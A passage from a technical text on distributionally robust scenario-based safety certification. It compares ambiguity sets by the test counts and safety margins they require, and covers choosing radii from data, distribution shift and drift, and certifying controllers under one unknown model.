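| Density ratio, M = 10 | 13,809 | 3.09 | 4.32 |
| Chi-square, r = 0.1 | about 16,400 | 3.14 | 4.36 |
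| Kullback-Leibler, r = 0.1 | about 82 million | 5.10 | 5.96 |
| Total variation or Prohorov, 0.005 | 2,757 | 2.58 | 3.96 |
| Total variation or Prohorov, 0.01 or more | no number is enough | none | none |
| No disturbance moves by more than 0.1 | 1,375 | 2.43 | 3.89 |
| Wasserstein, μ = 0.01, exact condition | uses P directly | 3.66 | – |
| Wasserstein, μ = 0.01, μ/R method | 6,901 | 4.13 | 5.42 |
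| Wasserstein, μ = 0.1, exact condition | uses P directly | 12.67 | – |
| Wasserstein, μ = 0.1, μ/R method | about 56,600 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| Known mean and variance only | no number is enough | 9.95 | – |

For the density-ratio and divergence sets, both numbers follow from the adjusted risk level ε′. A standard normal disturbance exceeds the smallest c with probability ε′, which is 0.005 for the density-ratio set with M = 2, 0.00084 for the chi-square set and 1.7 × 10^-7 for the Kullback-Leibler set.

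The test counts differ far more than the limits do. The Kullback-Leibler set needs 60,000 times as many tests as the ordinary bound, but its c is only about twice as large, because the tail of a normal distribution falls quickly. An engineer who knows P and can calculate the failure probability may be able to use a very small adjusted level, but one who has only a simulator may be unable to complete 82 million runs.

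Sampling can also add more margin than a modest amount of ambiguity does. Proving safety with failure-free tests raises c from 2.33 to 3.79, and a density-ratio bound of 2 then adds only 0.17.

For the Wasserstein set, the exact condition is that the most dangerous 1 per cent of disturbances lie, on average, at least μ/ε from failure. Those disturbances are above 2.33 and average 2.67. At μ = 0.01 the average distance must be 1, so c ≈ 3.67. The table's 3.66 is slightly lower because disturbances already past the limit have a margin of zero, not a negative one. At μ = 0.1 the average distance must be 10, so c rises to 12.67.

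That last limit is higher than the 9.95 for a known mean and variance. The worst distribution reaches it by moving 1 per cent of the probability out to 12.67, which raises the variance from 1 to about 2.5. The moment set therefore excludes this distribution, although it contains many others that the Wasserstein set leaves out.

### What more samples can and cannot buy

A density-ratio, chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set requires more samples and a stricter design. If the policy never fails under P, it is safe for every such set of finite radius, and enough tests will certify it. A Wasserstein or moment set instead requires more safety margin, which no number of samples can replace.

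Suppose the simulator limits the disturbance to between -3.5 and 3.5, and the policy fails only above 3.5. The policy passes every test, however many the engineer runs. But it is not safe for every distribution within a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, because that would require it to withstand disturbances up to about 3.63.

More samples help the μ/R method up to a point. With R = 1.25 and μ = 0.01, a policy needs c = 5.42 to pass 6,901 tests nine times in ten. If the engineer knew the exact probability of coming within R of failure, c = 4.13 would be enough. The exact condition lowers the required c to 3.66, and any smaller limit is unsafe for some distribution in the set.

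The engineer can also trade tests against margin by changing R. At R = 2, the method needs only 2,757 tests, but the smallest c rises from 4.13 to 4.58. At the larger radius of μ = 0.1, raising R from 10.25 to 11 cuts the number of tests from about 56,600 to 15,200 and raises the smallest c from 13.7 to 14.1.

For moment sets, more data makes the estimates of the mean and variance more accurate but leaves the factor of 9.95 unchanged. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* points out that these sets do not shrink to a single distribution even with unlimited data.

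### Why the two Wasserstein methods disagree

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, extend the exact condition from a finite list of data points to any P, including a normal distribution. They study classifiers, and their "distance to misclassification" is what is here called the safety margin. They start from a formula by Blanchet and Murthy for the worst-case violation probability:

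the minimum over R > 0 of μ/R + E_P[max(0, 1 − m/R)],

where m is the safety margin of a scenario and E_P is the average under P. The μ/R method has the same first term. Its second term is the probability that m is at most R, so it gives every scenario within R of failure a weight of 1. The exact formula gives a scenario at distance m only the weight 1 − m/R, which falls to zero at distance R.

At c = 3.66 the exact worst-case risk is 1 per cent, while the μ/R method gives at best 1.39 per cent, with R = 0.97. About 0.36 per cent of disturbances lie within 0.97 of the limit. The method counts them all as failures but deducts nothing from the budget of 0.01 for moving them past the limit, which would use 0.0024.

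The method then applies the whole budget again to the remaining disturbances, as if each had to move only 0.97, which adds 1.03 per cent. But only 0.0076 of the budget is left, and the next disturbances must move 1.18 on average, so the true addition is 0.64 per cent.

In the proof by Campi and colleagues, the double spending comes from the union bound and the understated distance from Markov's inequality.

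The gap depends on how the margins are spread out. Suppose policy A fails in 0.2 per cent of scenarios and has margin 5 in the rest. Policy B never fails, but has margin 0.1 in 2 per cent of scenarios and 5 in the rest. With μ = 0.001, the worst-case risk is 0.22 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B. The μ/R method gives the same answers if R is just below 5 for A and just below 0.1 for B, because under each policy the scenarios that the budget can move all have the same margin.

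These two policies also show that the choice of set can change which design looks better. B, which never fails under P, looks better under P and every divergence set, but A looks better under the Wasserstein set because a small shift could make B fail five times as often as A. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that minimising the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein set is equivalent to maximising the average margin over the most dangerous scenarios, whose share of all scenarios equals the optimal worst-case risk.

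An engineer who can measure margins can also use the weights in a test, since samples can bound the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. This helps when a few samples come within R of failure. If none do, all the weights are zero, and using them doesn't reduce the number of tests.

An optimiser can also minimise the weighted formula directly. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn it into a penalty on the size of the coefficients plus a "ramp loss", which is zero for points far enough on the correct side of the boundary and never exceeds 1. The problem is not convex, so an optimiser could stop at a poor solution, but in their experiments standard descent methods appeared to find the best one.

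### Equal radii do not mean equal doubt

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, so the table does not rank the distances. If Q is normal with standard deviation 1, a Kullback-Leibler set of radius 0.1 allows its mean to shift by 0.45, a chi-square set by 0.31, a total variation set by 0.25, and a Wasserstein set by 0.1. A density-ratio set around P allows no shift, whatever M is.

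A fairer way to compare is to choose a realistic change and use the smallest radius that covers it. In one case below, the mean of the disturbance moves from 0 to 0.1. In the other, its standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, which raises its variance by 21 per cent. These changes are modest. In the shift test by Pantazis and Chong, the mean of each disturbance moves by 0.12 standard deviations and its spread grows by about 5 per cent.

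| Ambiguity set | Radius for the new mean | Tests | Smallest c | Radius for the new spread | Tests | Smallest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changed distribution alone | – | 1,375 | 2.43 | – | 1,375 | 2.56 |
| Density ratio around P | infinite | – | – | infinite | – | – |
| Density ratio around a wider normal | 1.10 | 1,520 | 2.48 | 1.10 | 1,510 | 2.60 |
| Chi-square | 0.010 | 3,610 | 2.67 | 0.023 | 5,560 | 2.81 |
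| Kullback-Leibler | 0.005 | 4,560 | 2.74 | 0.010 | 8,350 | 2.94 |
| Total variation | 0.040 | none | none | 0.046 | none | none |
| Largest movement | 0.1 | 1,375 | 2.43 | infinite | – | – |
| Wasserstein, exact condition | 0.1 | – | 12.67 | 0.080 | – | 10.6 |
| Mean and variance, allowing for the change | – | – | 10.05 | – | – | 10.9 |

The first row assumes that the engineer can sample from the changed distribution. An engineer who was certain that only the mean could change, and by at most 0.1, would use c = 2.43. Any margin beyond that protects against other distributions in the set.

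The Kullback-Leibler set does much better here than in the first table. A radius of 0.01 is enough to cover either change, and the set then needs thousands of tests instead of millions. It did poorly at r = 0.1 largely because that radius is 20 times the one needed for this change in the mean. The chi-square set still needs fewer tests in both cases.

The Wasserstein set does badly because its radius limits only the average movement. An average of 0.1 can mean that every disturbance moves by 0.1, or that 1 per cent of them move by 10. If the engineer can rule out the second possibility by limiting the largest movement to 0.1, c falls from 12.67 to 2.43. But a limit on the largest movement can't cover the change in spread, because disturbances far out in the tail would have to move arbitrarily far.

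A divergence set needs a large radius to allow the same long moves of probability. Putting 1 per cent of the probability at or beyond 10 requires a Wasserstein radius of 0.073, which is less than the radius needed to shift the mean by 0.1. It requires a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.48, nearly a hundred times the radius needed for that shift, because values beyond 10 have almost no probability under P.

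The density-ratio set needs fewer tests than any of the divergence sets if the engineer changes the simulator. Sampling from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.05 covers the new mean, and a standard deviation of 1.1 covers the new spread. The small number of tests depends on the true distribution having a shorter tail than the one sampled.

### Which set for which doubt

The choice depends on how the engineer expects the samples to differ from reality:

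- If the simulator produces every relevant condition but may get the frequencies wrong, use a density-ratio bound and sample from a distribution with deliberately wide tails. This is usually the best choice when ε is very small.
- If the doubt is about the overall fit of a model and no one can bound the density ratio, consider a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set, preferably with a fairly large ε. At ε = 0.1, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 multiplies the number of tests by about 6, compared with 60,000 at ε = 0.01.
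- If a small fraction of situations could be anything at all, as with unmodelled faults, use total variation. That fraction must be smaller than ε. If the other situations may also shift slightly, use a Prohorov set.
- If readings may be slightly off because of rounding, calibration or sensor bias, check a neighbourhood of every sample. Set its size by the largest possible error if there is one. If only the average error has a limit, use a Wasserstein set and expect to need a margin larger than μ/ε for most scenarios.
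- If the samples are field data and conditions may also have changed a little since, a Wasserstein set can cover both problems with one radius. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses it in this way for sampling error and moderate shifts, on the condition that the true distribution lies in the set.
- If the mean and variance are trustworthy but the shape of the distribution is not, use a moment set. The engineer also needs a formula for when the system fails, and must be able to afford about ten standard deviations of margin at ε = 0.01.

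An engineer with good reason to believe that the true distribution lies in both of two sets can use whichever set is less demanding. In the example, if the disturbance's distribution is within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of P and has mean 0 and variance 1, the limit can be 9.95 instead of 12.67.

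## Setting the centre and the radius from data

The comparisons so far take the nominal distribution and the radius as given. In practice an engineer has to set both, and the radius may have to cover two errors. The first is sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it. It shrinks as data accumulate, and statistical methods can bound it. The second is shift, the difference between the process that produced the samples and the process the system encounters in use. More samples from the same source do not reduce shift, so the engineer has to estimate its size from deployment data or assume it.

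Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N samples probability 1/N, and let W be the Wasserstein distance. The triangle inequality adds the two errors:

W(Q, P̂) ≤ W(Q, P) + W(P, P̂).

If P is standard normal on a line, the sampling term averages about 1.3/√N. Adding a shift of 0.05 gives a total of about 0.18 for 100 samples, 0.063 for 10,000 and 0.051 for a million.

In scenario bounds, β already covers sampling error, so the radius μ has to cover only the shift. Sampling error does take up part of the radius when an engineer centres the set on the data, as in optimisation with the exact Wasserstein condition, or estimates the shift from two samples.

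### Sampling error and dimension

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use a theorem of Fournier and Guillin to bound the sampling error. For m > 2 uncertain quantities and any μ up to 1,

P^N{ W(P, P̂) ≥ μ } ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N μ^m).

Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives the radius

μ = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/m),

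and the ball of this radius around the data contains P with confidence 1 − β. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how quickly the tails of P fall. The theorem requires the average of exp(‖δ‖^a) to be finite for some a > 1. A bounded range of scenarios guarantees this.

The radius falls like N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as much data. With ten uncertain quantities, that is 1,024 times as much. The radius falls this slowly because turning P into P̂ means moving probability from every part of the space to a nearby sample, and in high dimensions even the nearest sample tends to be far away. In a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, the gaps between samples are of the order of 0.5 for a thousand points and 0.25 for a million. A trajectory with fresh noise in two variables at each of 25 steps has 50 dimensions, so halving the radius takes about 10^15 times as much data. Raising the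 confidence has a much smaller effect. Lowering β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 increases the radius by at most 7 per cent when m = 10.

In return, if P lies in the ball, the worst-case probability of any event over the ball is an upper limit on its probability under P. This holds for all events at once, including events that depend on the data, so an engineer can build a design from the samples and bound its risk with the same samples.

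For small risks, this approach needs many measurements even in one dimension. In the example with a standard normal disturbance, a radius of only 0.01 raised the smallest limit c from 2.33 to 3.66. Reducing the average sampling error to 0.01 takes about 17,000 measurements, whereas 1,375 failure-free tests are enough to certify a frozen policy directly if there is no shift.

An engineer who has fixed a policy and can compute safety margins can avoid the dimension problem by recording only each sample's margin. A margin is a single number, so if the margins have a light-tailed distribution, their sampling error falls as 1/√N regardless of how many quantities a scenario contains. The exact condition depends only on the margins.

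### Cross-validated and bootstrapped radii

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using the theoretical radius in practice. The known constants make the ball larger than it needs to be, the formula does not depend on the observed data values, and a certificate can hold even when P lies outside the ball. They suggest choosing the radius by testing candidate values on held-out data.

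In cross-validation, the engineer splits the data into, say, five parts, solves the problem on four of them for many candidate radii, and keeps the radius whose design performs best on the fifth. The engineer repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the five chosen radii. The bootstrap is used to choose a radius for reliability instead of performance. The engineer draws 50 new samples of size N from the data with replacement, and each sample leaves out about a third of the original points. The engineer then chooses the smallest radius for which the certified cost exceeds the average cost on the left-out points in a share 1 − β of the 50 trials.

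In their tests with ten financial assets, all these radii shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−1/2). At that rate, a hundred times as much data cuts the radius to a tenth, whereas the theoretical rate for ten dimensions cuts it only to 63 per cent. The bootstrap was conservative, as its certificates held noticeably more often than the targets of 75 and 90 per cent.

A radius chosen this way no longer comes with a proof that the ball contains P with confidence 1 − β, so it does not protect other designs or events. Its reliability is only estimated, and only for one problem and new data from the same source. Fifty resamples are also too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one in a million, so the method is no substitute for a guarantee with β = 10^-6.

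Rare failures cause a worse problem. To bound a probability, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn propose using the smallest radius at which the bound is no lower than the frequency in the held-out data. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent and 300 samples are split into five parts of 60. Each part has a 55 per cent chance of containing no failures. If the held-out part contains none, its failure frequency is zero, so every bound meets the condition and the method selects a radius of zero.

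### Learning the centre and the radius together

The centre need not be the data either. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), one model predicts the distribution and a second predicts the first model's error. Whatever the centre, the certificate requires only that the ambiguity set contain the true distribution with the stated confidence. If the engineer replaces the predicted distribution with a finite list of scenarios, the error this introduces must be added to the radius. In Guo's tests with a 95 per cent target, sets with a fixed radius that left out this error contained the true distribution 87.5 per cent of the time when the list was as long as the data set and 94.2 per cent when it was ten times as long.

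Guo calibrates the radius with conformal prediction across whole tasks. Each calibration task t has its own true distribution, so one can compute the actual distance R_t between that distribution and the predicted centre, then subtract the predicted radius to get an error. The engineer sorts the errors from all T tasks from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, and adds it to the predicted radius for the new task. The resulting ball contains the new task's distribution with probability at least 1 − β, provided the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

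This approach requires at least 19 tasks for β = 0.05 and at least 999,999 for β = 10^-6. The true distribution of each task must also be known, which in practice means using simulated tasks.

Guo tested the method on 25,000 simulated stocking problems, in which a seller orders goods before knowing the demand. The last column shows the average extra cost compared with the best possible decision.

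| Centre and radius | Truth inside the ball | Mean radius | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, bootstrapped radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Predicted centre, predicted radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predicted centre, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predicted centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The conformal step added nothing here because the predicted radius was already large enough. The better-calibrated sets led to worse decisions than the plain data did. The 95.5 per cent is also an average, and the rate ranged from 84 to 98 per cent across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

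A portfolio experiment shows how far a working certificate can be from containment. With a bootstrapped radius, the ball around the data contained the true distribution in none of 4,000 tasks, yet the certified cost held in all of them. (Guo measured containment there with an approximation to the Wasserstein distance that was off by 25 per cent on average in a small check, but a result of zero leaves little doubt.)

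The calibration fails when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. A ball around a learned centre contained the truth 94.7 per cent of the time when the new tasks resembled the calibration tasks, but only 76.2 per cent in one region that the training tasks had not covered, and 19.4 per cent when the prediction model had the wrong form. In that last case, a ball around the plain data did better, at 68.9 per cent.

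### Scarce measurements and a plentiful simulator

There are often too few real measurements for a scenario bound, but a simulator can produce any number of scenarios. For this case, Lam and Li (2018), in *Sampling Uncertain Constraints under Parametric Distributions*, use the real data to set the radius, then use the radius to set the number of simulated scenarios.

They assume that the true distribution belongs to a known family with p unknown parameters, such as normal distributions with unknown means. The engineer fits the parameters to n real observations by maximum likelihood and uses the fitted distribution as P. The ambiguity set contains the members of the family within chi-square distance r = q/n of P, where q is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. For large n, this set contains the truth with confidence about 1 − α. The adjusted risk level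 is

ε′ = ε + r/2 − √(εr + r²/4),

and the engineer draws enough scenarios from P to certify ε′ with confidence 1 − β. The two ways of failing add up, so the overall confidence is 1 − α − β.

In these experiments, the uncertain quantities are normally distributed with unknown means, there are as many of them as decision variables, and α = β = 0.05.

| ε | Decision variables | Real observations | Real observations a direct bound needs | Simulated scenarios | Mean true violation |
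|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 60 | 89 | 342 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 180 | 275 | 1,010 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 181 | 748 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 300 | 554 | 2,209 | 1.0% |

The designs were much safer than required because the fitted distribution usually lies well inside the radius and the true distribution is rarely the worst in the set.

The formula for ε′ is slightly looser than the exact chi-square formula, but using the exact one would save only about five scenarios in the first row. Lam and Li prefer chi-square to Kullback-Leibler after comparing it with a rough Kullback-Leibler bound. Chi-square also needs fewer scenarios when compared with the exact Kullback-Leibler bound. For the same confidence region, the Kullback-Leibler radius is 0.092 and the method needs about 500 scenarios instead of 342.

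A better centre also helps. For one normal quantity with an unknown mean, Lam and Li drew half the scenarios from the normal at each end of the confidence interval, instead of drawing all of them from the fitted one. This wider distribution cut the number of scenarios from 195 to 138. (Their text gives ε = 0.05 for this example, but the numbers match the formula only at ε = 0.1.)

The radius shrinks like 1/n whatever the dimension of the scenarios, because only p parameters have to be estimated from the data. But the engineer must assume that the family is right. If 1 per cent of journeys meet ice, 60 recorded journeys may well include none. A normal distribution fitted to those 60 would give ice almost no probability, and so would every other distribution in the set. For families other than normals with unknown means, the confidence 1 − α is also only approximate, and a large-sample approximation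 is least trustworthy when α is very small, such as 10^-6.

### Several sources with known shifts

None of this accounts for the difference between the source and deployment distributions. The simplest case is when somebody can bound that difference, for example because a company has sold similar products in other countries. Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources*, draw a ball around the data from each source. Each radius is the known bound on that source's shift plus its sampling error. The deployment distribution then lies in all the balls at once with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the individual β's.

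The overlap of several balls can be much smaller than any one of them. Suppose mean road friction is 0.7 in one region and 0.8 in another, and a third region lies within Wasserstein distance 0.06 of each. The means of two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them, so the mean in the third region is between 0.74 and 0.76. If the engineer had instead claimed a distance of at most 0.04 from each, at least one claim would be wrong, because no distribution could satisfy both.

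Scenario bounds can use the same idea without computing the overlap. Each source's data and μ give a limit of the form ε̄(k_R) + μ/R on the risk of the same design, and the smallest of these limits fails with probability at most the sum of the β's. If the design was built from one source's data, the other sources' data test it as a frozen policy.

The extra sources are useless for a guarantee if nobody can bound the shifts. Rychener and colleagues show this for an engineer with a few samples from the deployment distribution and many from elsewhere. The engineer can measure the distance between the data sets and widen the other balls accordingly, but the widened balls then contain the whole ball around the deployment samples, so they exclude nothing from it. The other data become useful again if the engineer has a prior belief about the sizes of the shifts, but the confidence then depends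 partly on that belief. In a simulated portfolio test with 5 samples from the target and 30 from a shifted source, the overlap of the balls gave the highest average return of the methods compared. Rychener and colleagues chose the radii using five more samples from the target, so those samples supplied some of the information about the shift.

### Distributions that drift

Field data may come from a process that changes while the engineer collects them. Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, let every scenario have its own distribution and assume a limit ρ on the Wasserstein distance between any two of them, or a separate limit for each pair. They use the pairing argument to show that checking a neighbourhood of radius R around a sample limits the extra risk from drift to ρ/R. (This lemma is the part to use. The limit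 in their main theorem for convex programs, as printed, exceeds 1 at any realistic sample size even without drift.)

For a frozen policy, the lemma shows how drift makes old tests less informative. Let ρ_i be the drift between test i and deployment, and suppose the tests are independent. If the deployment risk exceeds ε, test i finds a failure within R with probability at least ε − ρ_i/R. A test so old that ρ_i exceeds εR therefore contributes nothing to the bound.

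With a steady drift of v per test, the tests that still count can give confidence 1 − β only if

ε²R/(2v) ≥ ln(1/β), approximately.

For ε = 0.01, R = 0.1 and β = 10^-6, the drift must be below 3.6 × 10^-7 per test, because with faster drift no number of past tests is enough for the guarantee. At that limit, only the latest 2,760 or so tests are useful.

An alternative is to adjust the radius as data arrive. Guo tested this over 1,500 steps with an abrupt change partway through. A ball of fixed radius contained the true distribution at 59 per cent of the steps and never recovered after the change. A ball whose radius adapted to recent results contained it at 94.9 per cent, but took 123 observations to recover. That delay may be acceptable for managing inventory, but it is too long for a braking system.

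### Knowing the size of a shift, or only its direction

An engineer sometimes knows which way conditions will change but not how far. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare two methods for this situation. Distributionally robust optimisation fixes a radius and minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within it. Robust satisficing fixes an acceptable loss τ and finds the design with the smallest slope k such that the expected loss under any distribution exceeds τ by at most k times that distribution's distance from the data.

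Suppose the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is the design, and every past observation was z = 1. Distributionally robust optimisation with any radius below 1 chooses x = 1, as it would with no ambiguity. Robust satisficing with τ = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. The design x = 1 has a loss of 0 at z = 1, but 3 if z moves to 4, while x = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 at both values.

Li and colleagues prove that distributionally robust optimisation has a better error bound than robust satisficing, up to sampling error, when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because a radius of that size covers the shift completely. If the direction is known and the engineer guesses the size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far enough below the truth. When the slope is 40 per cent of the steepest possible, far enough means at most 60 per cent of the real shift. Li and colleagues point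 out that the training data alone give no principled way to set the radius or τ, so both methods still need outside information.

Their results apply to expected losses that change gradually with the scenario, whereas the indicator of a violation jumps from 0 to 1. But the inequality behind Campi and colleagues' bound has the same form as robust satisficing, since it limits the risk to a constant plus W(P, Q)/R for every Q. An engineer can therefore report the bound as a function of the shift W(P, Q) instead of committing to one μ. If 2,757 tests find no failure within R = 0.1, then with β = 10^-6 the risk is at most 0.5 per cent plus ten times the shift. Whoever deploys the system can then judge how large a shift is plausible.

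### Which distances samples can bound

An engineer with samples from both P and Q can estimate the Wasserstein distance between them by computing the distance between the samples. The error is at most the sum of the two sampling errors. This method fails for divergences because two samples of a continuous quantity have no values in common. The total variation distance between the samples is therefore 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, even if both samples came from the same distribution.

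An upper limit on a divergence from data always rests on an assumption, such as a parametric family or a smooth density. Suppose Q puts all its probability on a trillion values once drawn from P. The total variation distance between P and Q is 1, but an engineer would need around a million samples from Q to have a fair chance of seeing any value twice, and until then the data look just like data from P.

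The density-ratio bound M is the hardest to check, because it applies to every event, however rare. Let P be standard normal, so that a disturbance above 5 has probability 2.9 × 10^-7. If a thousand measurements from deployment include none above 5, the probability of such a disturbance under Q could still be as high as 0.003, at 95 per cent confidence. The data are consistent with a density ratio of about 10,000 there, and with arbitrarily large ratios further out in the tail. A finite M in the tails therefore has to be justified by physics or by a known limit on the disturbance.

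Wasserstein distances and variances also depend on the tails, because a few very distant cases can change them greatly and still be missing from the sample. This is why Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn have to assume light tails.

### Signs of a bad radius, and tests of containment

Some symptoms suggest that a radius is too small:

- The certificate fails on held-out data more often than β allows.
- The system breaks its requirement in use more often than the certified rate, by more than chance explains.
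- The balls around several sources have no distribution in common.
- Held-out performance is still improving as the radius grows.

Others suggest that it is too large:

- The certificate holds in every resample while held-out performance gets worse. In the portfolio tests of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, performance peaked at about the radius where reliability approached 100 per cent.
- The design hardly depends on the data. In the same tests, a very large radius led to equal shares of all ten assets.
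- No design is feasible, or the bound on the risk is close to 1.

A formal test of containment checks whether the probability of an event, or an average, differs between P and Q by more than the set allows. For example, if Q is in a density-ratio set with M = 2, an event with probability 0.01 under P has probability at most 0.02 under Q. If the event was chosen before looking at the deployment data, a thousand deployment records should contain about 20 such events at most. The probability of seeing 40 or more would be below one in 10,000, so the test would reject M = 2 if that happened.

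For a Wasserstein set, W(P, Q) is, by the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function whose slope is at most 1. The difference for any one such function is therefore a lower bound on the distance. The safety margin, which is a scenario's distance from failure, is such a function because moving a scenario changes its margin by no more than the distance moved. If the average margin in deployment differs from the simulated average by more than μ, after allowing for sampling error, Q lies outside the set. This test is a natural first choice because it responds to shifts towards failure.

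Passing the check may mean little, because detecting a shift as small as the radius can take a very large sample. The certificate for the braking controller covered shifts up to a radius of μ = 0.0005, while the margin varies between journeys with a standard deviation of 0.173. Measuring the average margin with a standard error of half that radius takes about 480,000 journeys.

No test can prove containment without further assumptions. If a thousandth of Q were replaced with situations of any kind, a thousand deployment records would still have a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Records from before release cannot show a shift that the deployed system causes. If the engineer has plenty of records from real use, an ambiguity set may be unnecessary, since 1,375 independent journeys without a failure are enough to certify the frozen braking policy at ε = 0.01 under Q itself. A robust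 bound is most useful when there are fewer records than that, and then at least part of the radius has to come from an assumption.

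## Many environments or one unknown world: what the samples stand for

Comparing a simulator with deployment records makes sense only if deployments follow some distribution. When each scenario is a whole environment, this is true if the environment changes from one deployment to the next. But sometimes there is only one real environment, and the engineer doesn't know which of many possible models describes it. The nominal distribution P then represents a belief about the true model, and the deployment distribution Q puts all its probability on that model.

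### Environments that vary

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone that must carry a load across a valley. Each day's weather gives a different model of how the drone moves, and the designers might require that the drone can complete the mission on at least 90 per cent of days. Past weather records supply P, and Q is the frequency of each kind of weather while the drone is in service. Under this frequency reading, a risk level of 10 per cent means about 36 bad days a year. The engineer can compare old records with new ones, and an ambiguity set can cover a change in climate.

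Badings and colleagues bound the share of days on which the drone can succeed, because one rare storm might make it impossible to guarantee success in all weather. The number of sampled days they need does not depend on how many random quantities describe the weather (900 in their drone study). They count a day as a success if some flight strategy works in that day's weather, which assumes that the operator sees the weather before choosing a strategy. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* covers the harder case where a single policy must work in environments that nobody has seen.

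### One environment that nobody knows

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, consider a single system whose exact parameters are unknown. Two numbers, each between −1/3 and 1/3, determine all the parameters, so the possible pairs form a square. The authors draw 5,206 pairs uniformly from this square and design a controller that keeps the output variance below 1.16 for every pair drawn. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-10, the theorem guarantees that the variance stays below 1.16 on at least 99 per cent of the square.

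The real system is one point in that square, and it could lie in the bad 1 per cent. A disc of radius 0.037 around the centre has less than 1 per cent of the square's area. The theorem alone would therefore allow the controller to exceed the limit for every system that close to the nominal one. (Campi, Garatti and Prandini simulated the nominal system separately, and the controller still reduced the noise well.)

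The two readings also differ when a company deploys many copies of a design. Suppose each of 1,000 copies meets its own independently drawn environment, and the violation probability is 1 per cent. About 10 copies will fail. If all 1,000 copies instead work in the same unknown world, and the engineer assigns 1 per cent probability to worlds where the design fails, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fails and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The expected number of failures is 10 in both cases, but the chance that all 1,000 fail is negligible when the environments are independent.

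### How far the truth is from a belief

Let δ* be the true model. Q puts probability 1 on δ*, so V_Q is 0 if the design is safe there and 1 if it isn't. A continuous P gives δ* probability zero. If P is instead a list of models with weights, it can give δ* a positive weight w. The definitions then lead to these distances:

| Measure | P continuous | P a list that gives δ* weight w |
|---|---|---|
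| Total variation | 1 | 1 − w |
| Hellinger | √2 | √(2 − 2√w) |
| Chi-square | infinite | 1/w − 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | infinite | ln(1/w) |
| Density-ratio bound M | infinite | 1/w |
| Wasserstein | average distance from a sampled model to δ* | the same |

If P is continuous, no useful divergence set contains the true distribution. Chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and density-ratio sets exclude it at any finite radius. A total variation set of radius 1 or a Hellinger set of radius √2 contains it, but only because such a set contains every distribution.

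The Wasserstein distance is finite but usually too large to help. The only way to turn P into a single point is to move every model to δ*, so the distance is the average length of those moves. The μ/R method must keep μ/R below ε, so it requires safety within a radius R of more than 1/ε times that average distance. Suppose the friction of one particular road is unknown, and P is uniform between 0.4 and 1.0. If the true value is 0.7, the average distance is 0.15. At ε = 0.01, the design would have to be safe within a radius of more than 15 around most sampled values, although the whole range is only 0.6 wide.

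An engineer who is sure there is only one true model needs only a weaker bound. V_Q is either 0 or 1, so any upper bound below 1 proves that it is 0, and R need only be larger than μ. But the Wasserstein set also contains the point distribution at every other model whose average distance from the sampled ones is at most μ, and the design must be safe in each of those models. If the true friction could be anywhere in the range, μ must be 0.3, and the design must be safe at every friction from 0.4 to 1.0.

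Checking neighbourhoods works better when the engineer uses the probability near δ* instead of the average distance. Suppose P gives probability at least w to models within R of δ*. If the design fails at δ*, each of those models has a failure within R, so each test finds one with probability at least w. The engineer can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that the design is safe at δ* after

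N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − w)

tests that find no failure within R. With R = 0.05, w is at least 1/12 wherever the true friction lies in the range, and β = 10^-6 requires only 159 tests. If measurements first narrow the range to a width of 0.1, w is at least 1/2 and 20 tests are enough. With ten unknown parameters, each with a range of 0.6 and an allowed error of 0.05, w can be as small as (1/12)^10, and the number of tests rises to about 855 billion.

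### Putting the truth on a list

If the true model is on a finite or countable list of models, the engineer can certify safety in it without checking neighbourhoods. If the true model has weight w, its density ratio is 1/w. Since V_Q is either 0 or 1, it is enough to show that the models in which the design fails have total weight below w.

For w = 10^-6 and β = 10^-6, this takes about 13.8 million sampled models without a failure. The probability that none of these draws is the true model is (1 − w)^N, which equals β. The guarantee therefore works because the engineer has almost certainly tested the true model, without knowing which one it was.

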